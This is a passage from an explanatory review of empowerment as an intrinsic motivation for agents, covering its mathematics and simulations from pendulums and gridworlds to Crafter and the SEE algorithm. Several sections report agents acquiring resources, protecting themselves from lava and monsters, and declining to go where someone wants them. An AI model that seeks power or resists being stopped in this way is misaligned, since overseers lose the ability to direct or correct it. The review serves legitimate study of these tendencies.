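| Empowerment at P = 1,000 (bits) | 6.98 | 8.97 |

With little power, the uncontrollable boat has more than twice the empowerment of the controllable one. An empowerment maximiser that could choose between them would choose the uncontrollable boat, giving up all control over one direction for finer control over the other. So high empowerment does not imply that an agent can bring about every outcome.

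The power limit determines which property of the Gramian matters most. At very low power, empowerment depends only on the largest eigenvalue. At very high power, differences in empowerment between controllable systems approach half the difference in the logarithm of the determinant. *Controllability Metrics, Limitations and Algorithms for Complex Networks* (2013) relates the determinant to the volume of states that the system can reach with one unit of energy. An uncontrollable system can reach only a flat slice of the state space, which has no volume, so the logarithm of its determinant is −∞, whereas the unreachable direction adds 0 bits to its empowerment.

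Salge and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulated pendulum. As they raised the power limit, a ridge of locally high empowerment appeared around the hanging position, and their controller left the pendulum there instead of swinging it up. They suggest that an agent with a strong motor can stay at the bottom because it has enough force to reach every relevant point.

### Differences between states

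A pendulum is not linear, so its gains depend on its position. For such systems, Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, compute the path the system would take if the agent did nothing, then measure how much a small action at each step would change the result. This approximation holds only for weak actions, but they argue that weak agents are the interesting case because an agent with unlimited strength can force a controllable system into any state.

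The controllability rank test gives rank 2 for a pendulum both near the top and near the bottom. The pendulum's empowerment differs between these positions because gravity amplifies a small push near the top and opposes it near the bottom. In *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, Zhao and colleagues derive the gains over three time steps, and one gain contains the cosine of the angle from upright, which is highest at the top.

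For a rough comparison, we can measure time in units of √(l/g), where l is the pendulum's length and g is gravitational acceleration. For a one-metre pendulum, one unit is about a third of a second. Over a horizon of two units, the Gramian's eigenvalues are 13.5 and 0.17 near the top, and 1.45 and 0.55 near the bottom. With a power of 1 and a noise variance of 1, empowerment is 1.93 bits near the top and 0.65 bits near the bottom.

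Tiomkin and colleagues connect empowerment to *Lyapunov exponents*, which measure how quickly small disturbances grow. If the agent acts only once and the horizon is very long, their sensitivity measure gives these exponents for the directions in which the agent can push. Empowerment therefore tends to be high in states where small actions have large consequences, and these states are often unstable.

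### Infinite control

If σ² is 0, the formula for a single input gives infinite empowerment for any gain other than 0. An agent that can choose any real number as its action and read the result with perfect precision could transmit unlimited information in the decimal places. Every state in which the action has any effect then has the same infinite score, so researchers usually add noise to their simulations.

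*C-STEP* (Daubt and Redder, 2026), a paper on safe robot navigation, instead redefines empowerment for machines without noise. It keeps the entropy of the outcome and drops the entropy that remains once the action is known. The entropy of the outcome is largest when all reachable states are equally likely, so this version of empowerment is the logarithm of the volume of states that the robot can reach within a given time without a collision.

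They justify this by adding a little noise and then shrinking it. Suppose a robot can reach any point on a four-metre stretch of corridor from one state and any point on a two-metre stretch from another. If the noise has a standard deviation of one centimetre, the robot's empowerment is about 6.6 bits in the first state and 5.6 in the second. With one millimetre, the figures are about 9.9 and 8.9. Both grow without limit as the noise shrinks, but the ranking of the states stays the same because the difference remains 1 bit, which is the difference between the base-2 logarithms of the two lengths.

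The new measure no longer gives the number of bits an agent could transmit. It depends on the unit of length and is negative when the volume is less than 1. The boat that cannot move sideways scores −∞, as it does on the determinant. A shutdown state also scores −∞, although its empowerment is 0 under the original definition. For a linear system with a fixed amount of energy, the volume is proportional to the square root of the Gramian's determinant, so the redefinition largely reproduces a measure that control engineers already had.

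Daubt and Redder estimate the volume from a sample of simulated paths (150 in their drone experiments), using only each path's final position. Two states would therefore get the same score if the drone could reach the same range of positions from both, even if the range of speeds it could reach differed.

### The sensor, the noise and the horizon

The original definition requires a designer to decide where noise enters. In the formula for a single input, it enters after the action has taken effect, as it would in an imprecise sensor. If it enters at the motor instead, the gain multiplies the noise as well as the action, and empowerment becomes ½ log₂(1 + P/σ²), whatever the gain. Empowerment is then no higher in states where small pushes have large effects than in other states. This is why Tiomkin and colleagues consider sensor noise essential for comparing states.

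The sensor's resolution can also create differences in empowerment between states. Salge and colleagues consider an agent that moves along a line in steps of 0.2, with positions rounded to the nearest whole number. From 1.5, it can reach positions that round to 1 and to 2, but from 1.0 all its moves round to 1, so it appears to have more control at 1.5. This difference is real if the agent's sensor actually rounds this way, but an artefact if the rounding only simplifies the calculation.

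Salge and colleagues also chose to limit power by capping the average of a² because this makes the problem solvable, though they note that a fixed range of accelerations would be more natural for a robot arm.

Tiomkin, Polani and Tishby find that, with a perfect sensor and a fixed total power, empowerment grows in proportion to the horizon at first and then approaches a finite limit. In a stable system, it levels off because the effects of early actions die away. If every disturbance halves at each step, a push from ten steps ago has less than a thousandth of its original effect. But if sensor noise builds up over time, as it does in their general model, empowerment falls to 0 as the horizon grows.

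### Imagined actions and actual ones

An empowerment maximiser scores a state with one set of actions but behaves according to another. In *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control*, Chung, Shah and colleagues (2026) try to close this gap with *model predictive control*. This kind of controller simulates many possible action sequences, uses the results to improve its plan, carries out the first action and then plans again.

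Earlier controllers for continuous systems measured empowerment with imagined actions that varied around zero, so they measured how much control the robot would have around the path it would follow if it did nothing, even when it was about to do something else. Chung and colleagues vary the imagined actions around the robot's plan instead. Water-filling finds the best spread of actions around each candidate plan, and the controller searches for the plan with the highest resulting score. If the plan is to do nothing, the score is the same as in the earlier method.

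Moving the centre of the imagined actions can change the score because the new plan takes the robot along a different path, where its actions may have larger or smaller effects. The move itself adds no information, for the same reason that c dropped out of the formula above. In a linear system, all plans would therefore get the same score.

The change also simplifies the calculation. The older method had to differentiate the empowerment score to find an action, which required second derivatives of the robot's dynamics. The new method tries out plans and compares their scores, so it needs only the first derivatives that measure the gains. In simulation, it returned a one-legged hopping robot to a stable crouch after a fall, where the older method failed. But the new method needs many simulated paths, and its performance depends heavily on the horizon. A longer horizon does not always help,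 and Chung and colleagues regard choosing it as an open problem.

The gap has narrowed but not closed, because the robot carries out only the centre of the distribution and none of the variations around it. The score therefore still measures available control rather than exerted control. The objective has also changed, since an empowerment maximiser, as defined earlier, adds up the potential empowerment of all the states it visits, whereas this controller looks for the single stretch of path along which its actions could most affect where it ends up.

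## Which states have high empowerment: theorems and small simulations

A pendulum has more empowerment upright than hanging, and a robot on a bare grid has more in the middle than in a corner. From 2005 onwards, researchers looked for a pattern in such cases by calculating empowerment for every state of a small simulated world. They suspected that central states, from which everything else is close, have high empowerment. In October 2026, Ji and colleagues proved a version of this that defines closeness between possible futures rather than places on a map.

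### Mazes and boxes

Klyubin and colleagues began with a ten-by-ten maze. The agent could move one square in any direction or stay put, and it sensed its position. Five-step empowerment ranged from 3.46 bits, where the agent could reach 11 squares, to 5.52 bits, where it could reach 46. On an open floor, it could have reached 61 squares from any position.

The squares with high scores also tended to be closer, on average, to all the other squares in the maze, including those more than five steps away. The five-by-five grid shows the same pattern. The centre has a two-step empowerment of 3.70 bits and is on average 2.5 steps from the other squares, compared with 2.58 bits and 4.2 steps for a corner. An agent that knows only its immediate surroundings can therefore sometimes find a place central to the whole world.

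In another early experiment, Klyubin and colleagues put a box in the middle of a grid and varied whether the agent could push it and whether it could sense it. The table shows how the box affected five-step empowerment.

| | Agent senses the box | Agent doesn't sense the box |
|---|---|---|
| Agent can push the box | Higher near the box | The same everywhere |
| Agent can't push the box | Lower near the box | Lower near the box |

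Unlike a fixed box, which is only an obstacle, a movable box adds outcomes for an agent that can tell them apart. Suppose the agent stands in a narrow corridor with the box on the next square to the east. In two steps it can end up on any of five squares. If it steps east and then back west, it ends where it began, but the box has moved. For an agent that senses the box, this is a sixth outcome, which raises its empowerment from 2.32 bits to 2.58. An agent that doesn't sense the box can move it in the same way, but its empowerment stays at 2.32 bits.

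In 2008, Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv followed up the link between empowerment and distance. They used *closeness centrality*, a measure from network theory that is high for a state if the routes from it to all other states are short. A state in the box world includes the positions of both the agent and the box, so a route may involve pushing the box. Empowerment correlated with closeness centrality in the box world and in randomly generated networks. The correlation broke down when the agent was too far from the box to reach it within its horizon, because the box then had no effect on empowerment.

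It is easy to invent worlds where something important lies just beyond the agent's horizon. In their 2013 introduction, Salge, Glackin and Polani suggested that the link may require a world that is similar throughout, and noted that nobody had even a partial account of when it holds. A longer horizon helps only up to a point, because eventually every square scores the same, as on the five-by-five grid. They call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", in which an all-powerful agent has no reason to be in one place rather than another.

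Jung and colleagues found local peaks of a different kind in a simulated taxi, a standard test problem in reinforcement learning. The taxi drives around a five-by-five grid, picks up a passenger at one of four stops and delivers them to another. Three-step empowerment was generally high in the centre and low in the corners. It also rose within two squares of a stop where a passenger was waiting and, once the passenger was in the car, within two squares of the destination. A taxi driver would want to go to these places, although the calculation included no reward for deliveries. Part of the rise at the destination was an artefact of the simulation, which returned the taxi to the centre of the grid after each delivery and so gave it one more place to end up.

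### Pendulum, bicycle and gymnast

Jung and colleagues then tried three balancing problems. The controller knew exactly how each machine would respond and always took the action that led to the highest score. It received no reward for keeping the machine upright.

- **Pendulum.** The motor was too weak to lift the pendulum in one swing. With a horizon of three steps, the controller rocked it back and forth, brought it upright and kept it there until the end of the 20-second run. Dynamic programming, which works out the best policy for a stated goal, produced nearly the same movements when the goal was to get the pendulum upright as fast as possible.
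- **Bicycle.** A bicycle that leaned more than 12 degrees had fallen, and no action had any effect after that, so its empowerment was 0. The controller kept the bicycle up for 20 seconds from a wide range of starting positions. In many of the runs where it failed, no controller could have prevented the fall.
- **Acrobot.** This robot resembles a gymnast on a high bar who can only bend at the hips. With a horizon of five steps, the controller swung it up into a handstand and held it there. This was the hardest of the three problems, but the controller had help. Besides full force in either direction, its actions included a "balance" move that Jung and colleagues took from a conventional handstand controller. The move is useless for swinging up, but it does most of the work at the top.

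In all three problems, the goal an engineer would set happens to be a state of high empowerment, as Jung and colleagues acknowledge. Their controller would fail if the task were to hold the pendulum at a slanting angle. They also tuned the horizon, the time step and the amount of noise separately for each machine by trial and error, looking for the shortest horizon that had the desired effect. The experiments show that suitable settings exist, but a researcher who knew what good behaviour looked like had to find them.

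In a further pendulum experiment, the controller had to learn from experience to predict the outcomes of its actions. It gave a bonus to actions whose outcomes were uncertain. Its behaviour became steady after three episodes of 500 steps. RMAX, a standard learning algorithm that received a penalty for not being upright, needed between 23 and 165 episodes, depending on how finely it divided the state space. Once trained, RMAX incurred a somewhat lower penalty than the controller. The difference in speed is hard to interpret, because RMAX also had to discover the penalty, and its cruder model required it to visit nearly every cell of its grid.

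Zhao and colleagues removed more of the hand-tuning in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*. Their neural networks learn a compressed description of states and action sequences in which the outcome is approximately a matrix times the actions, plus noise. The matrix depends on the state, and water-filling over its gains gives that state's empowerment. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then uses this empowerment as its only reward.

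Zhao and colleagues compared the method with two earlier estimators based on variational bounds. All three learned to keep a ball in the centre of a box, but only the new one consistently balanced a pendulum. It also worked when the agent saw the pendulum only as pairs of 64-by-64-pixel images. On a cart with a pole on top, an agent maximising empowerment eventually did about as well as one rewarded for keeping the pole upright. It learned about as fast as with the more informative of two such rewards. The method also kept a simulated one-legged robot standing, but they compared it there only with random actions, under which the robot always falls over.

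### Agents that rebuild their surroundings

An agent can also raise its empowerment by changing the world around it. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, tested this in a world of blocks loosely modelled on Minecraft. The agent could walk, pick up an adjacent block of earth, carry one block at a time, and put it down or destroy it. It had an exact model of how the world worked, and at each turn it took the action that led to the state with the highest estimated 15-step empowerment. Only the agent's final location counted as an outcome in calculating empowerment.

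With twelve actions there are about 15 quadrillion sequences of 15 steps, so the program tried 1,000 random sequences from each state and counted the locations where they ended. If only one sequence in a thousand leads to a location, a sample of this size misses it 37% of the time. The estimate is therefore biased towards locations that the agent can reach in many different ways. Salge and colleagues regard this as a useful side effect, since an agent is less likely to lose access to them.

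They put three kinds of agent into identical worlds of three by three blocks, eight high, with earth in the lower five layers. After 1,000 turns:

- An agent that could climb one block at a time had dug holes and built staircases, which gave it access to the upper levels.
- An agent that could fly had removed most of the earth, which was only in its way. It often left the corners standing, because clearing them would have meant leaving its good position in the middle.
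- An agent that could neither climb nor fly had usually done nothing. If it dug down, it could never get back up.

The third agent stayed on the surface partly because it could dig down from there. The estimate counted all the places below, though the agent would never visit them, which is another example of the gap between available and exerted control. A variant called *sustainable empowerment* counts only outcomes from which the agent can return.

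The climbing agent and the flying agent each ended up with a world that suited its own body better than the other's. So the state with the highest empowerment depends on the agent as well as the world, and a change to the world that raises one agent's empowerment can lower another's.

Salge and colleagues then added lava. An agent next to a lava block dies, after which its moves have no effect. In one world, a stream of lava cut the agent off from most of the land. The agent usually fetched a block from a safe distance, laid it across the stream and walked over. It could do this while comparing only the states one turn ahead, because each stage of building the bridge raised its score a little.

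In another world, lava spread from one corner until it threatened to cover the surface. Most often the agent built a small island. Sometimes it dug a cave, sealed the entrance and hollowed out tunnels, which gave it more room than an island, and sometimes it stopped the lava with a dam and a trench. It survived all of about 50 trials. All the trials started the same way, so the different strategies came from chance differences in sampling.

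Among the early simulations, these come closest to showing an agent protecting itself. The agent received no penalty for dying. It avoided death because a dead agent has no options, as Klyubin and colleagues had suggested in their footnote about predators. But nobody in the simulated world was trying to stop the agent, and it had an accurate model of everything that could kill it.

### The radius of the reachable futures

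Ji and colleagues replaced the correlations with a theorem. They look ahead a random number of steps, as in the definition of potential empowerment in terms of skills. We can imagine a clock that stops at each step with probability 1 − γ. For a given policy, each state then has some probability of being the one where the agent is when the clock stops:

p(s) = (1 − γ) × [P(s₀ = s) + γ P(s₁ = s) + γ² P(s₂ = s) + …]

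This list of probabilities is the policy's *state occupancy*. 𝒫(s₀) is the set of all occupancies an agent can produce from a starting state s₀. If two occupancies are in the set, so is any mixture of them, because the agent could toss a weighted coin to choose between the policies that produce them. In a world with finitely many states and actions, the set is a *polytope*, a shape with flat sides and corners.

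For example, an agent stands in front of three doors, each of which leads to a room it can't leave. For simplicity, suppose the clock never stops before the agent has gone through a door. Its policy can give the rooms any probabilities that add up to 1, and these combinations form a triangle. The corners are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), where the agent always takes the same door. If each door leads to its own room only 80% of the time and to each of the others 10% of the time, the triangle shrinks, because the agent can no longer be sure of ending up in any one room. Its corners are then (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8).

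To measure the size of such a set, Ji and colleagues use the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

D(p‖q) = the sum over all states of p(s) × log₂[p(s) / q(s)]

It is 0 if p and q are identical, and it is large if p often leads to states that q makes unlikely. It isn't an ordinary distance, because D(p‖q) and D(q‖p) can differ. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm uses the same formula to calculate how distinctive an action's outcomes are. Their Theorem 4.1 is

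E_pot(s₀) = min over q of max over p in 𝒫(s₀) of D(p‖q)

We pick a reference distribution q and find the reachable occupancy that diverges most from it. Then we move q until this greatest divergence is as small as possible. This minimum is the radius of the set, like the radius of the smallest circle that encloses a shape, and it equals the potential empowerment of s₀.

With reliable doors, the best reference is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). Each corner has a divergence of log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits from it, which is the agent's empowerment. Any other reference is worse. From (½, ¼, ¼), for example, the first corner is only 1 bit away, but the other two are 2 bits away. With unreliable doors, the best reference is the same and the radius is 0.66 bits. (In the full definition the clock can also stop before the agent moves. With γ = 0.9 this happens one time in ten and reveals nothing about the agent's choice, so the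 1.58 bits become 1.43.)

The proof uses the fact that, for any reference q, the average divergence of the skills' occupancies from q equals the mutual information between skill and outcome plus the divergence of the skills' average occupancy from q. The second term can't be negative, so for every q, some skill's occupancy diverges from q by at least the mutual information. The radius therefore can't be smaller than the empowerment. It can't be larger either. If some reachable occupancy diverged from the best skills' average by more than the empowerment, the agent could raise the mutual information by sometimes using the policy that produces that occupancy, so those skills would not have been the best.

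All the skills in an optimal set are therefore equally far from their average. The same was true of the earlier robot on very slippery ground, whose two actions both ended up with a distinctiveness of 0.322 bits. The optimal skills also lie at corners of the set of possible occupancies, because a mixture of two occupancies is always closer to the average than the farther of the two.

The equality between channel capacity and radius is a standard result of information theory. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine applied it to skill learning in 2022, and Ji and colleagues use it to compare starting states. Earlier work could equate empowerment with a count of reachable states only in worlds without noise. The radius also applies to noisy worlds and, in a more general version of the theorem, to continuous ones.

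The centre in the theorem is a distribution over future states, not the agent's location. A state has high empowerment if the futures the agent can reach from it are far apart, wherever the state lies on the map. The theorem does not imply that these futures are useful, and Ji and colleagues find only a limited link between empowerment and success at later tasks.

A small experiment by Ji and colleagues separates the two meanings of "central". In a five-by-five grid, an agent starts at the bottom of a hallway and needs a key from the top to enter some parts of the grid. The researchers calculated the empowerment of every state and trained the agent with it as the only reward. The agent went up the hallway, picked up the key and returned to the middle square of the grid. That square is halfway between the start and the key, so an agent drawn only to the middle of the map would have stopped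 there on the way up. Being on the middle square with the key is a different state from being there without it, and only the first gives access to the whole grid.

The experiment is also a very small example of acquiring a resource. The agent had no explicit reward for collecting the key, and collected it because of what it could do with it afterwards. The discount factor was 0.99, so the delay from the detour mattered little compared with the time the agent could then spend in the better state.

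### Why doorways score high

Lemma 4.2 relates empowerment to the number of attempts an agent needs to end up in a particular state. In each attempt, the agent starts from s₀ and follows one skill until the clock stops. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, the agent needs 1/p attempts on average. It can either draw a new skill at random for each attempt or use the same skill every time. Potential empowerment is the logarithm of the expected number of attempts with random skills minus the logarithm of the expected number with a single skill, averaged over skills and the states they lead to, for the best set of skills.

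With the three reliable doors, reaching a given room takes three attempts on average with random choice and one with the right skill, a saving of log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. With unreliable doors, a skill takes 1.25 attempts on average to reach its own room, a saving of 1.26 bits over random choice, and ten to reach either of the others, a loss of 1.74 bits. The skill leads to its own room 80% of the time, so the average saving is 0.66 bits, the same as the radius.

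Ji and colleagues title the lemma "Bottleneck states are high potential empowerment states", but the formula holds for every state. It explains why a doorway *could* score high. An agent in a doorway gets to very different places depending on which way it goes, whereas most of what it can do from deep inside a room leaves it in that room. Whether the doorway scores higher than the room's interior depends on the layout and the horizon.

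For example, two five-by-five rooms lie side by side, with a wall between them and a one-square doorway in the middle of the wall. Without noise, and with a fixed horizon, we can count the reachable squares:

| Steps ahead | Squares reachable from the doorway | Empowerment in the doorway (bits) | Squares reachable from the centre of a room | Empowerment at the centre of a room (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
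| 2 | 9 | 3.17 | 13 | 3.70 |
| 4 | 29 | 4.86 | 27 | 4.75 |
| 6 | 47 | 5.55 | 35 | 5.13 |
| 10 | 51 | 5.67 | 51 | 5.67 |

With two steps, the walls beside the doorway limit how many squares the agent can reach. With four or six, access to both rooms more than makes up for this, and with ten the agent can reach every square from either place.

Ji and colleagues found the same kind of dependence in two eight-by-eight grids with a dividing wall, one with an opening in the centre and the other with an opening in a corner. With γ = 0.5, the clock stops after one step on average. Empowerment was then highest at the opening in the first grid, but in the middle of each half in the second. With γ = 0.95, the clock stops after 19 steps on average, and empowerment was highest around the opening in both grids. Jung and colleagues had already written that empowerment would usually detect such "gateways"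 only when they lay within the agent's horizon.

In the lemma, every attempt starts from the same state, which is not how an agent normally moves. Ji and colleagues therefore also analyse an agent that draws each new skill in the state where the last one ended. For this agent, a closely related quantity measures how much committing to the first skill shortens the journey to later states. In both grids, this quantity again peaked at the openings.

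A narrow place can have low empowerment, however. Zhao and colleagues mapped empowerment in a box whose two halves are connected by two tunnels, each ten units long. Their agent moves at most half a unit per step in each direction and looks five steps ahead, so it can't get out from the middle of a tunnel within its horizon. Empowerment was low there, as it was in the corners of the box. A tunnel connects two large areas, as a doorway does, but this raises empowerment only if the agent can reach them within its horizon.

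Ji and colleagues calculated all their maps from known transition probabilities, in grids of at most 64 squares. Even in grids this small, the polytopes have far too many corners to list, so a solver searched for corners in 500 or 1,000 random directions from each starting state. The resulting scores are therefore lower bounds. The agent is also alone in these grids, so nobody else can close its doorways or take its key.

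## What agents trained to maximise empowerment do

A researcher can calculate the empowerment of every state in a grid of 64 squares before the agent moves. In a large world, the agent has to estimate its empowerment while it is still learning what it can do, so its estimates change.

### The first learned estimates

The decoder that Mohamed and Rezende introduced in 2015, which later papers call VIM, was one of the first methods to learn to estimate empowerment from experience. After checking it against exact values in small static worlds, they tried it in worlds that change. The agent looked five steps ahead and always took the action that led to the highest expected empowerment. When lava flowed into a maze, it saved itself by walling off a corridor. In a simulation with rolling balls, it learned to escape from a predator. Capture moved the agent to a random place, where its earlier actions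 no longer affected its position, and this loss of control, rather than death, was its only reason to flee.

LatentGCE, the method from *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, balanced a pendulum and kept a one-legged robot upright. The method has to try a wide enough variety of action sequences where empowerment is high, which gets harder with more joints on the robot or more objects in its world.

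Exploration is another difficulty, and an empowerment bonus does not always help with it more than a curiosity bonus does. In *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments*, Massari, Biehl and colleagues (2021) added an empowerment bonus to agents' task reward. The bonus measured how much knowing the agent's action improved a prediction of what it would see next. In a world of three rooms, it cut the average time to solve the task from 6.7 million steps to 0.67 million, but a curiosity bonus cut it to 0.33 million. The empowerment bonus did better than curiosity in a corridor with a key, and in a third world the differences were not significant.

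Without a task reward, the results were worse. Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, put agents in the corner of a grid with walls, deadly lava and slippery ice. An agent whose only reward was one-step empowerment stayed in its starting state for 10,000 steps and never died. A second agent, which learned from images, explored its starting room but did not leave it in a million steps. The first agent probably stayed put because it calculated its empowerment from what it had learned so far. Its model began by treating every outcome of an untried action as equally likely, so unfamiliar places seemed to offer it no control. When Mantiuk and colleagues added a reward for gaining information, the first agent explored most of the grid and avoided the ice and lava once it recognised them.

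### Using skills to measure control

In October 2026, Ji and colleagues published *Scaling Empowered Agents*, which introduces the SEE algorithm (for "Skills Estimate Empowerment"). SEE trains two policies together. The *skill policy* measures how much control the agent has in a state, and the *potential policy* looks for states where this measurement is high. Each round of training works roughly as follows:

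1. The potential policy controls the agent for the first 100 steps of an episode.
2. The program then draws a random code for a skill, and the skill policy follows that code until the episode ends.
3. A classifier compares an earlier state with a later one and learns to pick out the code that the agent was following. It turns each state into a point in an abstract space and recognises a skill by the direction in which the point has moved.
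4. The skill policy receives a higher reward the more confidently the classifier picks out the correct code.
5. Another network learns to predict the discounted average of these rewards from any state. SEE averages its predictions for eight random skills, and the result is both the estimate of that state's empowerment and the potential policy's reward.

If the predictions are accurate, the estimate is a lower bound on the state's potential empowerment. It can be far too low if the agent has not yet learned good skills. The agent therefore goes where its current skills work well, which may not be where it could have the most control. Ji and colleagues prove that alternating between training the classifier and improving the skills never lowers the mutual information if the classifier is perfect. They acknowledge that their neural networks do not meet this condition.

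SEE also departs from the definition of empowerment to encourage exploration. The reward in step 4 includes a correction that turns the classifier's raw score into a proper comparison of probabilities, but this correction discourages exploration. SEE omits it for the first 30% of training, phases it in over the next 50% and applies it fully only in the last 20%.

Switching between the policies within an episode matters because it lets the agent practise its skills in the places the potential policy reaches. When Ji and colleagues instead trained the two policies separately from the same starting state, the agent still learned skills there, but the potential policy no longer reliably found high-scoring places.

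### An ant, a ball and three blocks

Ji and colleagues first tested SEE on simulated robots. The "ant" is a four-legged robot in a walled arena with a ball. In BuilderBench, a gripper can push three blocks. A designer must choose which variables the classifier treats as outcomes, but the policies always receive the full state.

| Experiment | What counts as an outcome | Where the potential policy goes | What the skills do |
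|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | All 42 variables, including joint angles and the positions of ant and ball | To the centre of the arena | Walk off in different directions |
| AntSoccer | The ball's position | To the ball | Kick and dribble it in different directions |
| BuilderBench | The three blocks' positions | Behind the blocks | Knock them in different directions |

The potential policy behaved this way consistently across five training runs per experiment, each with a different random seed. Once it reached the centre or the blocks, it stayed there, much as an empowerment maximiser stays in the middle of a small grid. The first two experiments use the same robot and arena, but in AntSoccer the ball starts at the centre and the robot starts most of the way there. The potential policy therefore heads for much the same part of the arena in both. The skills reflect the choice of outcome more clearly,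 because they spread out the robot in one experiment and the ball in the other. An empowerment maximiser seeks control over a particular outcome, which the designers chose in these experiments.

VIM and LatentGCE did much worse with the same variables and number of training steps. Their ants barely moved in the first experiment and did not approach the ball consistently in the second. The LatentGCE ant sometimes kicked the ball into a corner, where it can be kicked in fewer directions. In BuilderBench, agents trained with either method disturbed the blocks but did not stay near them.

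This comparison probably overstates SEE's lead over VIM. Neither older method has a complete public code base, so Ji and colleagues wrote their own versions. Their VIM failed to find the high-empowerment region even for a ball in a box, though VIM had found it in the earlier comparison with LatentGCE. SEE's comparison with LatentGCE is fairer, because their version of LatentGCE did find the right regions in the two simple test problems.

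Some variants of SEE got high scores for trivial behaviour. If an agent can control its joints precisely, it can make each skill recognisable with a slightly different twitch. SEE normally adds noise to the classifier's input states, so movements smaller than the noise do not help. Even so, when Ji and colleagues replaced the classifier's comparison of directions with a more flexible network, the ant covered less ground while its estimated empowerment rose. In AntSoccer, the same change reduced the number of one-metre squares that the ball covered from 539 to 280, out of 576.

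A classifier that always compared outcomes with the state in which the skill began had the same problem in Ant, though it worked in BuilderBench and AntSoccer. This version is closer to the definition of empowerment, which is conditional on a starting state, but SEE uses it only in the computer game described next and uses a looser version for all three robot experiments. An agent that maximises its estimated empowerment may therefore not seek control in any ordinary sense, and Ji and colleagues had to choose the design that produced meaningful behaviour.

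### Achievements in Crafter

*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game modelled on Minecraft. The player collects materials, makes tools and has to eat, drink and sleep. Zombies roam the grassland, in larger numbers at night, and skeletons live in the caves. The episode ends if the player's health reaches zero. There are 22 achievements, such as collecting a resource, making a tool or defeating a monster. The game's total reward per episode is roughly the number of achievements unlocked, and it averages 14.3 for expert human players and 2.1 for random play.

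Ji and colleagues used Craftax-Classic, a faster version of the same game, and defined outcomes by the 12 numbers in the agent's inventory. They left out health, hunger and thirst because an agent seeking empowerment over its health would try to gain the ability to set it to any value, and might learn a skill for hurting itself.

Without any reward from the game, the agent unlocked 7 to 8 achievements per episode after a billion steps of training. According to Ji and colleagues, the best earlier method without a task reward reached about 5.5 with the same amount of training. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (Mohamed, Ji and colleagues, 2026) introduced that method, which trains an agent to be curious by rewarding it for reaching states from which the future is hard to predict. The method had outperformed three older exploration methods in the game.

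SEE had two advantages in this comparison. First, for every step that counts towards the billion, it used another 0.9 steps in copies of the game, where it tried out new skills from saved positions. A robot in the real world cannot copy its surroundings this way. Second, the agent was trained to control its inventory, and many of the achievements consist of collecting a material or making a tool, both of which can increase that control.

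The number of achievements is also a poor guide to empowerment. When Ji and colleagues left out the correction to the skill reward throughout training, the agent unlocked more than 9 achievements, but its scores no longer validly estimated a lower bound on empowerment. When they applied the correction from the start, the agent unlocked far fewer. With the looser classifier, achievements stayed high while the empowerment estimate collapsed. Exploration therefore accounts for a good part of the result. The published settings are for runs of two billion steps, and the correction reaches only 40% of its full strength after one billion.

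An earlier study of people playing Crafter has a similar ambiguity. In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) let adults and children play for up to 20 minutes without telling them the aim of the game. Players with higher total empowerment unlocked more achievements. But the researchers calculated empowerment from what each player had already tried, counted unexplored actions as uncontrollable and added it up over all states. Somebody who tried more things would therefore tend to score higher on both measures, whether or not they were looking for control. None of the artificial agents in the study had empowerment as its reward.

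### Resources, houses and survival

Ji and colleagues also compare the agent's behaviour in Crafter with long-standing predictions about empowerment. In one episode, the potential policy collected wood, built a crafting table and made a wooden sword during its 100 steps. From there, different skills led the agent to make a pickaxe, plant a sapling, collect stone, build a furnace, sleep or defeat an enemy. Estimated empowerment rose as the agent gathered materials. This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that an agent rewarded for control acquires resources, although the inventory was what it sought to control.

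They describe this pattern as "accruing and spending power". In all four experiments, the estimate rose while the potential policy was running and fell once a skill began. In Crafter, for example, a skill may use up wood. The plots come from one training run per experiment, with four skills each. The fall is also partly a product of the set-up, because the program switches to the skill policy after 100 steps, and that policy is rewarded for exerting control instead of having it available. An empowerment maximiser on its own would have no reason to switch. It would use up resources only to reach a state with more control, as the agent does when it uses wood to build a crafting table.

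The agent's most striking behaviour was house-building: early in training, it surrounded itself with plants and crafting tables. Ji and colleagues interpret this as a defence against the enemies that appear at night. They illustrate it with one run and show selected episodes from the other four runs in which the agent also placed objects around itself, but they do not report how often this happened.

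Their interpretation is plausible, but there are others. Ji and colleagues list building houses among the skills, so the behaviour may not come from the potential policy. Placing a table or a plant also changes the inventory, which helps the classifier to recognise a skill even if the object doesn't protect the agent. Comparing how often the agent builds with and without zombies would help to separate these explanations. Hafner had already seen agents build houses, tunnels and bridges while maximising the game's own reward, so the behaviour is not specific to empowerment.

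The agent also learned to dodge and kill zombies and skeletons. Its health was not one of the variables it was trying to control, but a dead agent cannot change its inventory, so it had to stay alive to keep its empowerment. Ji and colleagues compared it with an agent that received a reward of 1 for each step it survived and 0 when the episode ended. That agent learned to survive but not to do more complex crafting. This suggests that the first agent's toolmaking was more than a by-product of staying alive, though they give no figures for the comparison.

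This is stronger evidence of self-preservation than the earlier simulations with lava, because the agent had to learn what was dangerous in a much larger world. But all the dangers were part of the game, and none of the four experiments included an off switch or a person who might want to stop the agent.

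## Whether more empowerment means more success at tasks

In Crafter, an agent that sought only control over its inventory also unlocked achievements. Researchers had hoped for such results since at least 2013, when Salge and colleagues proposed the "AI Empowerment Hypothesis". It holds that empowerment motivates an agent without a task, yet leads to behaviour "beneficial for a range of goal-oriented behaviour".

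The formula for empowerment contains no goal or reward, but the behaviour it produces may still suit some tasks better than others. Salge and colleagues noted that an empowerment maximiser will not go to a state with low empowerment, even if somebody wants it there. They left open when maximising empowerment would help with a task that somebody specifies later.

### A floor under the return

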